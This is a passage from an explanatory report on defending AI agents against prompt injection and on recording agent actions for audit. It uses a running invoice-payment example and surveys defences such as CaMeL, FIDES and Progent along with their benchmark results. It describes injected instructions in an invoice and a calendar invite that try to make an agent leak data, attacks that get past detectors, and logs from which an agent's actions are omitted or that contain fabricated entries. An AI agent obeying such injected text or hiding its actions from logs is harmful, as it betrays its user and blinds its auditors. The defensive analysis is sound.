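A sandbox can close some of these gaps by allowing network connections only to the gateway. It is much less effective at screening content. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message.

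The payment service's check is the hardest to avoid, because that service moves the money. It can confirm that invoice 731 is approved, unpaid and for $480, whichever program sent the request. But it couldn't stop an agent from mailing the supplier list, because it would never receive that request.

### Prompt injection as a problem of authority

The agent can mail the supplier list because Dana can. Neither Northfield nor the person who added the line to the invoice has that permission. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way to bypass authorization, in which the agent follows instructions in untrusted content using the user's authority. Prompt injection is a form of the confused deputy problem.

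On this view, a check can stop an attack without recognising it, by confirming that someone entitled to permit the action has done so. No wording in the invoice can supply that permission, whereas an attacker can change the suspicious wording that a detector relies on.

| Check | Does it stop the supplier list? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore orders in documents | Perhaps | The model may follow the invoice anyway |
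| Detector of injected text | Perhaps | The line may resemble ordinary invoice text |
| Dana's role | No | It covers reading supplier files and sending mail |
| Sandbox that permits mail | No | The mail system is an allowed destination |
| Grant for this task | Yes | Northfield is the only permitted recipient |
| Rule against untrusted influence | Yes | Text from outside led to the call |
| Rule about who may read the data | Yes | The outside address may not receive the list |

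The grant is enough here because Dana's task is narrow. If the added line had instead told the agent to attach the supplier list to Northfield's receipt, the recipient would be correct, and a grant that restricted only the recipient would allow the message. To stop it, the system would also have to keep track of what is in the message.

### Labels on data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them along as the data are combined, and checks them before anything leaves the system. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built such a system, FIDES, at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

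**Labelling.** Each piece of data gets one label for whether the system trusts its source and another for who may read it. For Dana's task, these could be:

| Data | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice 731 | Untrusted | Accounts team, Northfield |
| Northfield's address in the supplier file | Trusted | Accounts team, Northfield |
| Receipt | Trusted | Accounts team, Northfield |
| Supplier list | Trusted | Accounts team |

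**Propagation.** If the agent makes *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* counts as trusted only if both *x* and *y* do, and only people who may read both may read *z*:

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

A message containing both the receipt and the supplier list is therefore for the accounts team only. A model's output gets the combined label of everything in its conversation, because nobody can tell for certain which parts influenced it.

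**Rules at the exits.** Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels. A consequential call, such as a payment, must come from trusted data. A message *m* may go only to people who may read everything in it:

recipients(*m*) ⊆ readers(*m*)

Mailing the supplier list to the outside address breaks both rules. Attaching it to Northfield's receipt breaks the rule about readers, even though Northfield is the right recipient for the receipt.

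Unfortunately, these rules would also stop Dana's payment. Once the agent has read invoice 731, its whole conversation is untrusted, so it can no longer pay anything. When Costa and colleagues added such checks to an ordinary agent, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

### Keeping the invoice away from the planner

FIDES and another system, CaMeL, reduce this problem with the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model chooses the tool calls without reading untrusted data, which is read by a second, quarantined model that cannot call tools.

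In FIDES, the host stores the invoice's text and gives the planner only a name for it, such as "invoice_text". The planner can pass that name to a tool or have the quarantined model extract something from the text. It can also open the text, but then its conversation becomes untrusted and the exit rules restrict what it can do next.

The planner can also get a little information about the invoice at low risk by sending the quarantined model a question, such as whether the invoice mentions a discount, and restricting the answer to yes or no. An attacker might be able to change the answer but cannot fit a new instruction into it. A company could decide to allow consequential actions based on such answers.

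CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the planning model write a short program before the agent reads any untrusted data. For Dana's task, it might be:

```
invoice  = read_invoice(731)
order_no = extract(invoice, "order number")
supplier = read_supplier("Northfield Supplies")
receipt  = pay_invoice(731, amount=480)
send_mail(to=supplier.email, subject=order_no, attach=receipt)
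```

An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the company's rules before every call. The invoice can affect the subject of the message, but it cannot change the recipient or add a line of code that mails the supplier list.

A fixed program can still contain branches. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, acknowledges that untrusted data can determine which branch runs. If Dana's program uploaded the receipt to a website whenever the email bounced, a fake bounce message could trigger the upload. The attacker could trigger only branches that the planner had written.

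### What the tests found

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. The attacks are instructions planted in the data that the agent reads. Costa and colleagues reported these results in 2025 for agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no attack taking place:

| Tasks completed | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
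|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without checks, and none once the checks were on. FIDES without its exit rules let 21 attacks through, so hiding the text was not enough by itself. FIDES recovered part of the lost work in every setting except travel, where GPT-4o had trouble using the stored text properly. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a stronger model.

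CaMeL shows a similar trade-off between blocking attacks and completing tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands reran it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with two recent models in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). With its rule checks off, it completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other, and a few attacks succeeded. With the checks on, it blocked the attack in every run that finished, but completed only 37.5% of the tasks with either model. The margins of error are wide for so few tasks, but a drop of nearly half is unlikely to be due to chance.

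The reruns also showed why a fixed program needs the checks. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack required a tool or file that the task's program wasn't expected to use, so it should have failed even without the checks. Two of these attacks succeeded with the checks off because the user had told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planner had written a program that turned whatever was in the file into tool calls.

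### Leaks, forged invoices and interruptions

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks information. Suppose a program sets a public value to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a secret balance is below some level. If the value stays "yes", it keeps its public label, although it now reveals that the balance is not below that level. Retries can also leak secret data, because CaMeL does not track the loop that controls them. When a rule blocks a program, CaMeL may try again, and each failure can reveal one more yes-or-no fact about the data.

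The researchers built an alternative on a small programming language, with computer-checked proofs that labels follow data through every program written in it. Their banking agent completed 65% to 75% of tasks, depending on the model, and two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. To complete some tasks, the agent can declare untrusted data acceptable for a particular use, but it must do so before reading the data.

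Both successful attacks exploited that exception. The user told the agent to pay according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a malicious payment request. When the researchers removed the exception, the system blocked the attack but could no longer do the task with a genuine file either. A company faces the same limit if Dana tells the agent to pay an invoice as written and the invoice is forged. Labels show that the invoice came from outside, but not whether the company owes the money. For Dana's actual request, the approved invoice and the $480 in the grant would have to establish that the payment is owed.

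*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) tests a different design, TACIT, which doesn't separate the planner from untrusted data. The agent writes code, and a compiler rejects any code that could send protected data somewhere forbidden. On AgentDojo, TACIT blocked every attack but one and completed a share of tasks comparable to CaMeL's. The remaining attack arguably failed too, since the agent booked the right hotel. The benchmark counted the attack as successful because the agent quoted reviews that mentioned another hotel.

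Counting completed tasks may also be an unfair way to judge such systems. Many real agents ask a person before every consequential action, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that label checks should get credit for the approvals they make unnecessary. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking for approval. FIDES completed 50.1%, and the paper's own system, PRUDENTIA, completed 59.1%.

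PRUDENTIA tells the planner which rules apply so that it can avoid breaking them. It also lets the user endorse a piece of text as trusted. If a colleague emails Dana ten tasks, Dana can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This helps with consent fatigue, but if Dana endorsed the email carelessly, any instructions injected into it would become trusted too.

Running costs vary a great deal with the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It reports extra use of tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, of 1.88 times for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version. The FIDES version uses more because it sends the full history back to the planner at every step, whereas the CaMeL version plans once.

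### Rules for each tool call

Progent, the system by Shi and colleagues, requires much less rebuilding, because it checks only tool names and inputs. A language model writes the rules from the user's request, and ordinary code enforces them. For Dana's task, they might be:

```
allow read_invoice  when invoice == 731
allow read_supplier when name == "Northfield Supplies"
allow pay_invoice   when invoice == 731 and amount == 480
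allow send_mail     when to ends with "@northfield.example"
```

Progent refuses any call that matches no rule, so the agent cannot mail the outside address.

The model can also propose new rules as the agent learns more. After the agent finds Northfield's exact address, for example, the model might restrict "send_mail" to that address alone. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and *A*(*P*′) is the set that the new rules would allow, Progent accepts the change automatically only if:

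*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A solver, a program that can settle such logical questions, compares the new rules with the old ones. If the line in the invoice misleads the model into proposing a rule for the outside address, the solver detects that the new rules would allow more than the old ones. The change then needs approval, either by a person or automatically under settings the company chose in advance. In the tests, 6% of changes needed approval.

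With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench, according to the paper's May 2026 version. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before on both benchmarks. The researchers automatically approved every proposed expansion to imitate a careless user, so the results depend partly on the model's judgement about which rules to write. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

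The rules above would still let the agent attach the supplier list to a message to Northfield, because they restrict the recipient but not the attachment. Shi and colleagues accept that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. A tighter rule on attachments would help here, and so would labels on the supplier list.

Progent also did badly in later tests with vaguer tasks. Ma and colleagues used AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark in which users make requests such as following a colleague's emailed instructions. An agent on GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of these tasks without a defence and 6.7% with Progent. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure fell from 36.7% to 1.7%. For many such requests, the first rules allow the agent only to read, since the user hasn't named any action, and the agent can't do the job if the later rules don't allow enough.

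### Fixed rules or a model's judgement?

The alternative to rules is a model that looks for trouble. It might be a small classifier that detects injected text, or a larger model that judges each action, like Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic reviewers. Ma and colleagues tested several kinds of defence on the same AgentDojo tasks. They first used a fixed attack, then injected text that they revised up to six times using only the knowledge of whether earlier attempts had worked. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

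| Defence | How it works | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adapted attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67% | 59% | 52% |
| PIGuard | A model detects injected text | 44% | 0% | 28% |
| DataFilter | A model removes injected text | 65% | 13% | 33% |
| DRIFT | Rules, with a model that looks for conflicting instructions | 49% | 3% | 6% |
| Progent | A model writes rules and code enforces them | 63% | 8% | 8% |
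| CaMeL | Code checks the source of data | 26% | 0% | 0% |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time but failed against more than a quarter of the adapted ones. Against an undefended agent, the adapted attacks were less successful than the fixed one, partly because the researchers required them to differ from every known attack used as a starting point. CaMeL was the most robust defence, but it also prevented the most ordinary work. Across all five models in the study, it let through at most 1.8% of attacks, and agents using it completed between 26% and 53% of tasks, compared with 63% to 89% without a defence.

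All of these defences can look better when they are tested with a newer model. Even with no defence, only 1.8% of the adapted attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, far fewer than against GPT-4o-mini. But an attacker who can send a company hundreds of invoices may need only one to work. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and others in which attacks defeated a combination of two model-based defences every time, and twelve other defences with similar ease.

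A fixed rule is more predictable than a model because it always gives the same result for the same call and labels. That also makes its mistakes consistent. If somebody labels all invoices as trusted, the exit rules will let an invoice's instructions through every time.

On 1 December 2026, AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, a service that offers this kind of predictability (Wheatley, 2026). Customers describe what their agents may do, the service converts the description into strict rules, and software uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents will stay within them. Unlike testing, a proof can cover every possible request. For example, it could establish that no combination of rules ever lets "ap-agent" pay more than $1,000, but not that $1,000 was the right limit or that Dana wanted a particular payment.

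Model-based guards cover more kinds of problems than rules do. No rule in Dana's grant concerns an invoice that looks forged, but a model might detect that the layout has changed or the price has doubled. A guard can also examine the agent's written answers, which Progent does not check. Small classifiers take little compute and need no labels or rules for each task. However, they also remove useful text by mistake, which is why PIGuard's agent completed so few ordinary tasks.

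Fixed rules therefore make sense for actions that move money or disclose data, with a model-based guard added for problems that no rule covers. The guard should be able to block a call that the rules allow, but not to override a block by the rules.

The wording of Dana's request also affects how often an attack succeeds. Ma and colleagues grouped AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had left open. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 43% of cases when the request specified everything, 64% when the agent had to look up a detail, as in "pay the bill in this file", and 88% when the user left the choice of action to the file. If Dana names invoice 731, $480 and Northfield, the model has less to take from the invoice and the rules have exact values to enforce.

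### Tool servers without a lock

None of these checks on the agent helps if a stranger can call the payment tool directly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, investigated how often tool servers allow this. They used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find 28,715 possible MCP servers, then contacted each one and confirmed that 7,973 were live. The 41% figure that Wei and Xiong cite is based on these live servers.

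| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, so the 40.55% is less alarming than it looks. But one was a company's internal customer database, which its owner had mistakenly put online without authentication. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or office addresses.

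The researchers then tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Many could expose private data or let an attacker take over a user's account. The most common kind, found on 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets a program sign itself up to use a server without anyone approving it. This is convenient when many different agents need to connect, but it also lets an attacker's program register.

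The 119 servers were not a random sample. The researchers considered only the 1,118 servers that advertised automatic registration, then removed duplicates and servers they could not test. They dropped 316 because strict company access controls kept the researchers out, and those servers may well have been among the better protected. The result is strong evidence that flaws are common on servers open to outside programs, but it does not show that every OAuth server has one.

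A smaller study, *Exposed by Design* (2026), found in August that 380 of 414 servers lacked OAuth. This figure includes servers with a fixed token or key, so it is not comparable with the 40.55%. Some of those tokens were predictable or empty and gave almost no protection. In a wider group of 640 servers, it counted 687 tools that offered to run commands on the server without authentication. An attacker who finds such a tool does not need to trick an agent with a line in an invoice.

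## What must be recorded so that an agent's action can be reviewed?

An auditor may question a payment months after it passed every check. Suppose the auditor is reviewing the payment to Northfield and finds one line in the payment service's log: "Dana paid $480." The line doesn't show whether Dana or the agent made the payment, which invoice it settled or who authorised it.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) argues that organisations should keep records for the people who will have to judge a system. The paper calls this reviewability. It concerns automated decisions about matters such as credit and housing, and takes the idea from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. Judges generally examine how a decision was made, not whether it was right. They ask whether the official considered everything relevant and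 nothing irrelevant, and whether the official improperly left the whole decision to somebody else. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, so much depends on evidence of the process. This focus on process suits AI agents, because a reviewer may never learn why a language model chose a particular call but can still find out who authorised it and within what limits.

Cobbe and colleagues want records to be relevant to the reviewer, accurate (which includes being complete), proportionate and comprehensible. "Dana paid $480" is too little information, but 400 pages of raw model output would also fail, since the important part can be hard to find. Sometimes nobody records a fact because nobody realises it will matter, which they call "unwitting opacity". For this reason, they would have an organisation start keeping records when it first decides to acquire a system. In Dana's company,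 the sponsor's file should show who tested "ap-agent" and who chose its $1,000 limit. The record of each payment then only has to identify the version in force.

### From one log line to a reviewer's questions

The payment service needs to record Dana, who asked for the payment, and "ap-agent", which made the call, in separate fields. It also needs to record the agent's version and the run number. The company may change the model or its instructions every few weeks, so an investigator who tests the agent in May could be testing a different version from the one that paid the invoice in November.

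The next fields identify the grant of authority, its version and the version of the company's policy, because a limit that is $1,000 today may have been $400 on the day of the payment. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes recording every change in an agent's authority, including approvals, revocations and expiries. A reviewer could replay these changes to find out what the agent was allowed to do at 10:42. If a helper made the call, the record must also include the whole chain of delegation back to Dana. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a record of only the last actor is insufficient because it doesn't show whose authority that actor was using.

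Records often omit the details of a tool call. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is draft guidance that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has since adopted. Its seven minimum audit requirements include the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the action, the decision and the time. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that these requirements leave out the call's arguments, such as the recipient of an email. A log could meet all seven and show that Dana's agent had permission to send mail at 10:43, but not whether the message went to Northfield or to a stranger.

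A reviewer also needs to know what the agent read. If somebody had added a line to invoice 731, its text might explain an otherwise baffling payment. The record should therefore identify each input, its source and the exact version the agent saw.

The record should include the decision to allow a call and the rule that allowed it, so that whoever maintains the rules can find and fix a faulty one.

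The record of an approval should show exactly what the person approved. In one of Zhao's examples, a firm's policy is that a person must approve any email its agent sends outside the firm if it has an attachment. The agent sends such an email to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in its chat window, but the authorization server has no grant for that message. The click shows only that the agent's software logged a confirmation. To count as approval under the policy, the click would have to be part of a grant that specifies the recipient and the attachment. The record should also include what the person saw on the screen. If the screen showed $48 and the agent paid $480, the approval does not cover the payment.

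Finally, permission to act doesn't prove that anything happened. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) deliberately disrupted a system that logs each decision before sending it to the agent's software. In 4,548 cases, the decision arrived after that software had stopped waiting for it, so an "allow" in the log did not mean that the call had run. The payment service therefore has to add its own record of the payment.

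### A complete record for invoice 731

With all these fields, the record of the payment might look like this:

```
{
  "time": "2026-11-10 10:42:07",
  "requester": "dana",
  "task": { "id": 881,
            "request": "Pay invoice 731 and mail Northfield the receipt" },
  "agent": { "id": "ap-agent", "version": "3.2", "run": "r-5502" },
  "chain": ["dana", "ap-agent"],
  "grant": { "id": "g-881", "version": 1, "expires": "12:00" },
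  "policy": "accounts-payable, version 14",
  "call": { "tool": "pay_invoice", "invoice": 731,
            "amount": "480.00 USD", "payee": "Northfield Supplies" },
  "inputs": [
    { "item": "invoice 731", "source": "outside", "hash": "6e1f..." },
    { "item": "Northfield file", "source": "company", "hash": "c07a..." }
  ],
  "decision": { "result": "allow", "rule": "pay-within-grant",
                "facts": ["invoice approved by purchasing manager",
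                          "no earlier payment"] },
  "approval": { "by": "dana", "time": "10:40:51", "grant": "g-881",
                "shown": "Pay Northfield $480 for invoice 731, once" },
  "effect": { "status": "paid", "receipt": "R-20418",
              "time": "10:42:09", "reported_by": "payment service" }
}
```

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. If the company keeps the invoice, a reviewer can recompute the hash and confirm that the agent read that exact version.

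The company would assemble this record from entries written by three programs, using the task number to match them. The authorization server would record the approval, the host would record what the agent read, and the payment service would record whether money moved.

| Missing field | What the reviewer cannot establish | How that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Who wanted the payment | A colleague with no right to pay may have asked for it |
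| Agent version and run | Which software acted | The current version may behave differently |
| Chain | Whether a helper made the call, and for whom | The company may revoke the wrong agent's access |
| Grant and policy version | What the limits were at the time | Somebody may have raised the limit the next day |
| Call details | What the agent requested | It may have paid invoice 713 |
| Inputs | What could have influenced the agent | An altered invoice may still be in the files |
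| Decision and rule | Why the check passed | A faulty rule may stay in use |
| Approval and text shown | What Dana agreed to | The screen may have shown a different amount |
| Effect | Whether Northfield got the money | The payment may have failed after the check |

### Recording who acted for whom

Companies will find it easier to combine their records if they use the same words for the connections between them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published a general vocabulary for this in 2013, called PROV. It describes entities, such as an invoice, activities, such as a payment, and agents. PROV uses "agent" broadly, so Dana and the company are agents too. In simplified notation, the payment looks like this:

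```
used(payment-731, invoice-731)
wasGeneratedBy(receipt-731, payment-731)
wasAssociatedWith(payment-731, ap-agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(ap-agent, dana, payment-731)
actedOnBehalfOf(dana, company, payment-731)
```

The third item in the last two lines limits the relationship to this payment, so the record does not make "ap-agent" Dana's representative in everything. Under W3C's definition, whoever the delegate acts for keeps some responsibility for the outcome. In an example that the data-modelling project LinkML reproduces, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All are responsible in some way, but PROV does not specify how much. A PROV record would give a court the path from the payment to the company but would not settle who has to bear a loss.

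Surapani and colleagues note that following the "actedOnBehalfOf" links from beginning to end reconstructs the chain of delegation. A reviewer can also follow the "used" and "wasDerivedFrom" links back to the documents behind an action. If the agent had mailed out the supplier list, the first path would lead to Dana and the second to the altered invoice.

An "actedOnBehalfOf" line needs signed evidence to support it, just as the agent's request does. Surapani and colleagues describe the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which stores what a person authorised at the start of a session. Each agent then adds a signed entry when it passes the work on. A reviewer can later check the whole chain of entries without contacting the systems that produced it.

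A valid signature proves that somebody with Dana's key delegated some authority, but not that Dana understood or intended every result. Surapani and colleagues call this the "intent gap". If Dana signs a grant to "settle Northfield's account" and the agent pays three invoices, the signature is equally valid whether Dana expected one payment or three. A narrower grant would help with this problem, unlike more cryptography.

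### Making changes to the log visible

A dishonest employee, or an attacker who has taken over the agent, may want to alter the log afterwards. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it. If *e*ᵢ is entry number *i* and *H* is the hash function, then:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ followed by *e*ᵢ)

Here is a chain of three entries. The codes are invented and much shorter than real ones, which typically have 64 characters.

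| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana authorises "ap-agent" to pay invoice 731 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | The policy check allows a payment of $480 | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | The payment service pays Northfield $480 | a94b | 25f0 |

If somebody changes $480 to $4,800 in entry 2, the entry's hash changes to, say, d337, but entry 3 still contains a94b as the previous hash. A program that recomputes the chain detects the mismatch.

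A forger who controls the whole log can also recompute every later hash, and the new chain will look valid. The usual remedy is to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the forger can't change it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorization system for agents, suggests a public log or storage that doesn't allow overwriting. If the company had sent 25f0 to its auditor at 11:00, the auditor would notice that the forged chain ended in a different hash.

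A chain can also lose its newest entries without detection, because the remaining entries still match. If entry 3 disappears, for example, entries 1 and 2 still pass verification. Shaw tested whether this happens when equipment fails, using a decision point that must save each decision to the chain before it answers, and returns an error if it can't. Shaw made parts of the system crash, freeze, slow down or run out of storage in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and every decision that reached a client was in the chain. In a comparison where the database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk, crashes lost seven decisions over five runs, and all the damaged chains still passed verification.

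Saving first took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, and one customer's chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, so another system's speed could be very different. If all 200 employees at Dana's company used agents that took 160 actions a day each, the company would need far less, an average of about 1.1 decisions a second over eight hours.

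### Why the agent should not keep the only record

A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones and does nothing about events that nobody recorded, so it matters who writes the log. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 frameworks for running agents. In all of them, only the host program, which the study calls the harness, wrote the log.

The study also tested whether readers could detect a bad record. It ran five harnesses on fourteen tasks, then asked language models and a panel of people to examine the records. Some readers identified what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten, but even the best reader noticed only half of the changes the researchers had made to the records. When the sandbox kept a separate ledger of what passed between the harness and the model, comparing it with the harness's record revealed both omissions and additions. Zhao reports that in an earlier version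 of the work, a hash chain over the harness's own log caught none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness caught all 28.

Zhao proves that a log kept by the agent or its operators is not enough, however carefully they sign it. Suppose the company claims that "ap-agent" had a grant for every payment it made in November. In one possible case, the agent makes three payments, all with grants. In another, it also makes a fourth payment without a grant and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, but the claim is true only in the first, so anyone who confirms the claim from the log alone would be wrong in the second.

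Disproving the claim takes much less evidence than proving it. One payment by the agent without a grant is enough, provided that the list of grants is complete. If part of the list is missing, nobody can tell whether the payment had a grant. Zhao would report the missing part as a record-keeping failure but would not assume that the payment broke the rules.

The payment service and the mail system are well suited to keep a second record of the agent's actions, because they already keep logs and the agent doesn't need access to those logs. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, the user's software, the agent and each service record their own part, and a shared identifier connects the entries. The service should record the request it received, without relying on the agent's description of it. The records then go to a store separate from the agent.

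If Dana's company runs all of these systems, an outsider still has to trust the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about logs that show any tampering but remain under their operator's control. Kühlewind and Birkholz also accept that their design fails if every operator colludes or a service refuses to record what happened. Payments are easier to check because Northfield's bank keeps its own record of the $480. When the agent reads a supplier file, there may be no record outside the company.

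### Seven requirements for authorising agents

A log can contain only information the system has. If the payment service is never sent the information that the agent is acting for Dana, better logging there won't reveal it. In September 2026, Surapani and colleagues proposed seven requirements for authorising agents, and record-keeping depends on most of them.

| Requirement | In Dana's task | What remains unsolved |
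|---|---|---|
| 1. Attributability | The company can trace the payment through the agent to Dana | Tracing a chain through several companies, each of which checks only its own part |
| 2. Explicit delegation | The grant specifies the invoice, amount, recipient and deadline | Turning an ordinary request into exact terms without having to trust the model that does it |
| 3. Attenuation | A helper never gets more authority than the agent has | Checking this between systems that describe permissions differently |
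| 4. Aggregation bounds | The agent can't combine permitted facts to reveal more than the task needs | Almost everything, since no system limits the combined use of information to the task |
| 5. Temporal validity | Authority ends with the task, and Dana can withdraw it sooner | Stopping helpers and pending calls when the task changes |
| 6. Runtime enforcement | An independent program can block each call | A standard that makes every call pass through such a program |
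| 7. Tamper-resistant, attributable audit | Reviewers can reconstruct the payment from records that nobody can quietly alter | Matching logs between companies without exposing private data |

The fourth requirement is the least well met. Surapani and colleagues compared the list with ten families of mechanism, including roles, OAuth and sandboxes, and found that each met that requirement partially at best. Existing mechanisms meet the first, fifth and seventh requirements well within one organisation, but not when a task crosses into another. The second and third have adequate technical building blocks but lack a shared vocabulary.

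Three kinds of system were also assessed against the seven requirements. A tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol with OAuth partly met the audit requirement. Amazon's Bedrock Agents did better on audit and linked every call to the agent's role, but not to the person behind it. An illustrative workflow between two companies met none of the seven.

These ratings are judgements based on published documents, not tests of the systems. Two authors rated each combination of requirement and mechanism separately and initially disagreed on nine of the 70. Mechanisms may also exist outside the literature they reviewed. They propose the list without claiming that it is complete. Shaw's experiment suggests clarifying the seventh requirement to say that a tamper-resistant log must also be complete.

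### How many organisations can trace an agent's actions?

Surapani and colleagues cite a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, ran the survey online with 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata, which sells identity software, paid for it and helped to write the questions.

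The Cloud Security Alliance's announcement describes the 28% as able to trace actions "to a human or system", while a post by Strata uses the phrase "human sponsor". If the announcement is closer to the wording of the actual question, the 28% might include a company that could trace the payment only to "ap-automation", and the share able to reach a person could be lower. But a company that can trace actions everywhere except in one old system would not be counted in the 28%.

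Surapani and colleagues go too far when they suggest that, if the survey is representative, accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments. Respondents outside the 28% may be able to trace many of their agents' actions. The 28% figure is also a self-assessment, since nobody asked respondents to trace an actual payment. It is consistent with another result from the same survey, that only 21% keep a live register of their agents. In a second Cloud Security Alliance survey, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), which the company Aembit commissioned, 68% could not clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. The surveys are reasonable evidence that the problem is widespread, but they give only a poor estimate of its size.

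### An agent's stated reasons

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging an agent's reasoning as well as its calls, including the plans it rejected and how the documents it retrieved influenced it. This can save an investigator a lot of time. For example, if the agent wrote that it was mailing the supplier list "as the invoice requests", the investigator would know to read the invoice next.

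But such an explanation is weak evidence of what caused the action, as with the PocketOS agent's account of the deletion it carried out. A better test would be to run the task twenty times with the original invoice and twenty times with the added line removed, using the recorded version of the agent and fake payment and mail systems. If the agent mailed the list in most of the first set of runs and none of the second set, that would be strong evidence that the line mattered. The company can do this only if it kept the invoice and can still run that version of the agent.

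### Refused attempts

A log of only successful actions would leave out many attacks. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise a week's meetings. One calendar invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The agent tries to look up the salary and then to send the email, and the system blocks both calls. The record should include both attempts, the rules that blocked them and the invitation that prompted them. Otherwise, the company wouldn't learn that the agent had followed a stranger's instruction, and the same invitation might reach an agent with weaker checks.

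Some refusals are mistakes, and a record of them helps somebody find and correct the rule responsible. For example, a rule might block receipts to Northfield because the supplier has a new address. Surapani and colleagues propose showing the user a readable account of each refusal. The user could then confirm the refusal, allow the action once or approve something narrower.

### Private data in the log

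A complete record of Dana's task could contain Northfield's bank details, Dana's messages and the text of every document the agent read. A thief might find the log more useful than any single file. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest putting only a hash of a conversation in a shared log and storing the conversation elsewhere. However, a hash doesn't hide short, predictable values well. There are only a million possible amounts up to $10,000, so a computer could hash them all and find the one that matches the log. Combining each amount with a long random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the random value stays secret.

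Deleting an old entry would break a hash chain, but the company can still delete private data. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers fingerprints of the private content, and the system encrypts and stores the content itself. After the retention period, the system erases the content and keeps the fingerprints, so the chain still passes verification. But a reviewer can then no longer check the invoice for an added line, so the company should keep the content at least as long as anyone can dispute the payment.

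Different reviewers need different parts of the record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes giving auditors the policy versions and the scope of the agent's credentials. A person affected by an action would see only that action, the reason given for it, who is responsible and how to get a remedy. Northfield could then check its own payment without seeing what other suppliers charge.

### Too many records to read

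Dana's agent would produce 40,000 action records in a working year, and 200 such agents would produce eight million. Nobody can read them all, so software has to do most of the comparison. It could check every payment against a grant and a bank entry, and flag those that don't match, along with unusual refusals. An auditor should still read a random sample of the rest, in case the matching rules are wrong.

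Detailed provenance adds a lot of data, since one task may involve dozens of calls and thousands of documents. Surapani and colleagues mention keeping full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the others. But reading a file can seem harmless until its contents appear in an email. For ordinary reads, the company could record the requester, the task, the file and its hash, which would be enough to find out later which run had opened the price list.

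## Who reviews the action, and what can they do about it?

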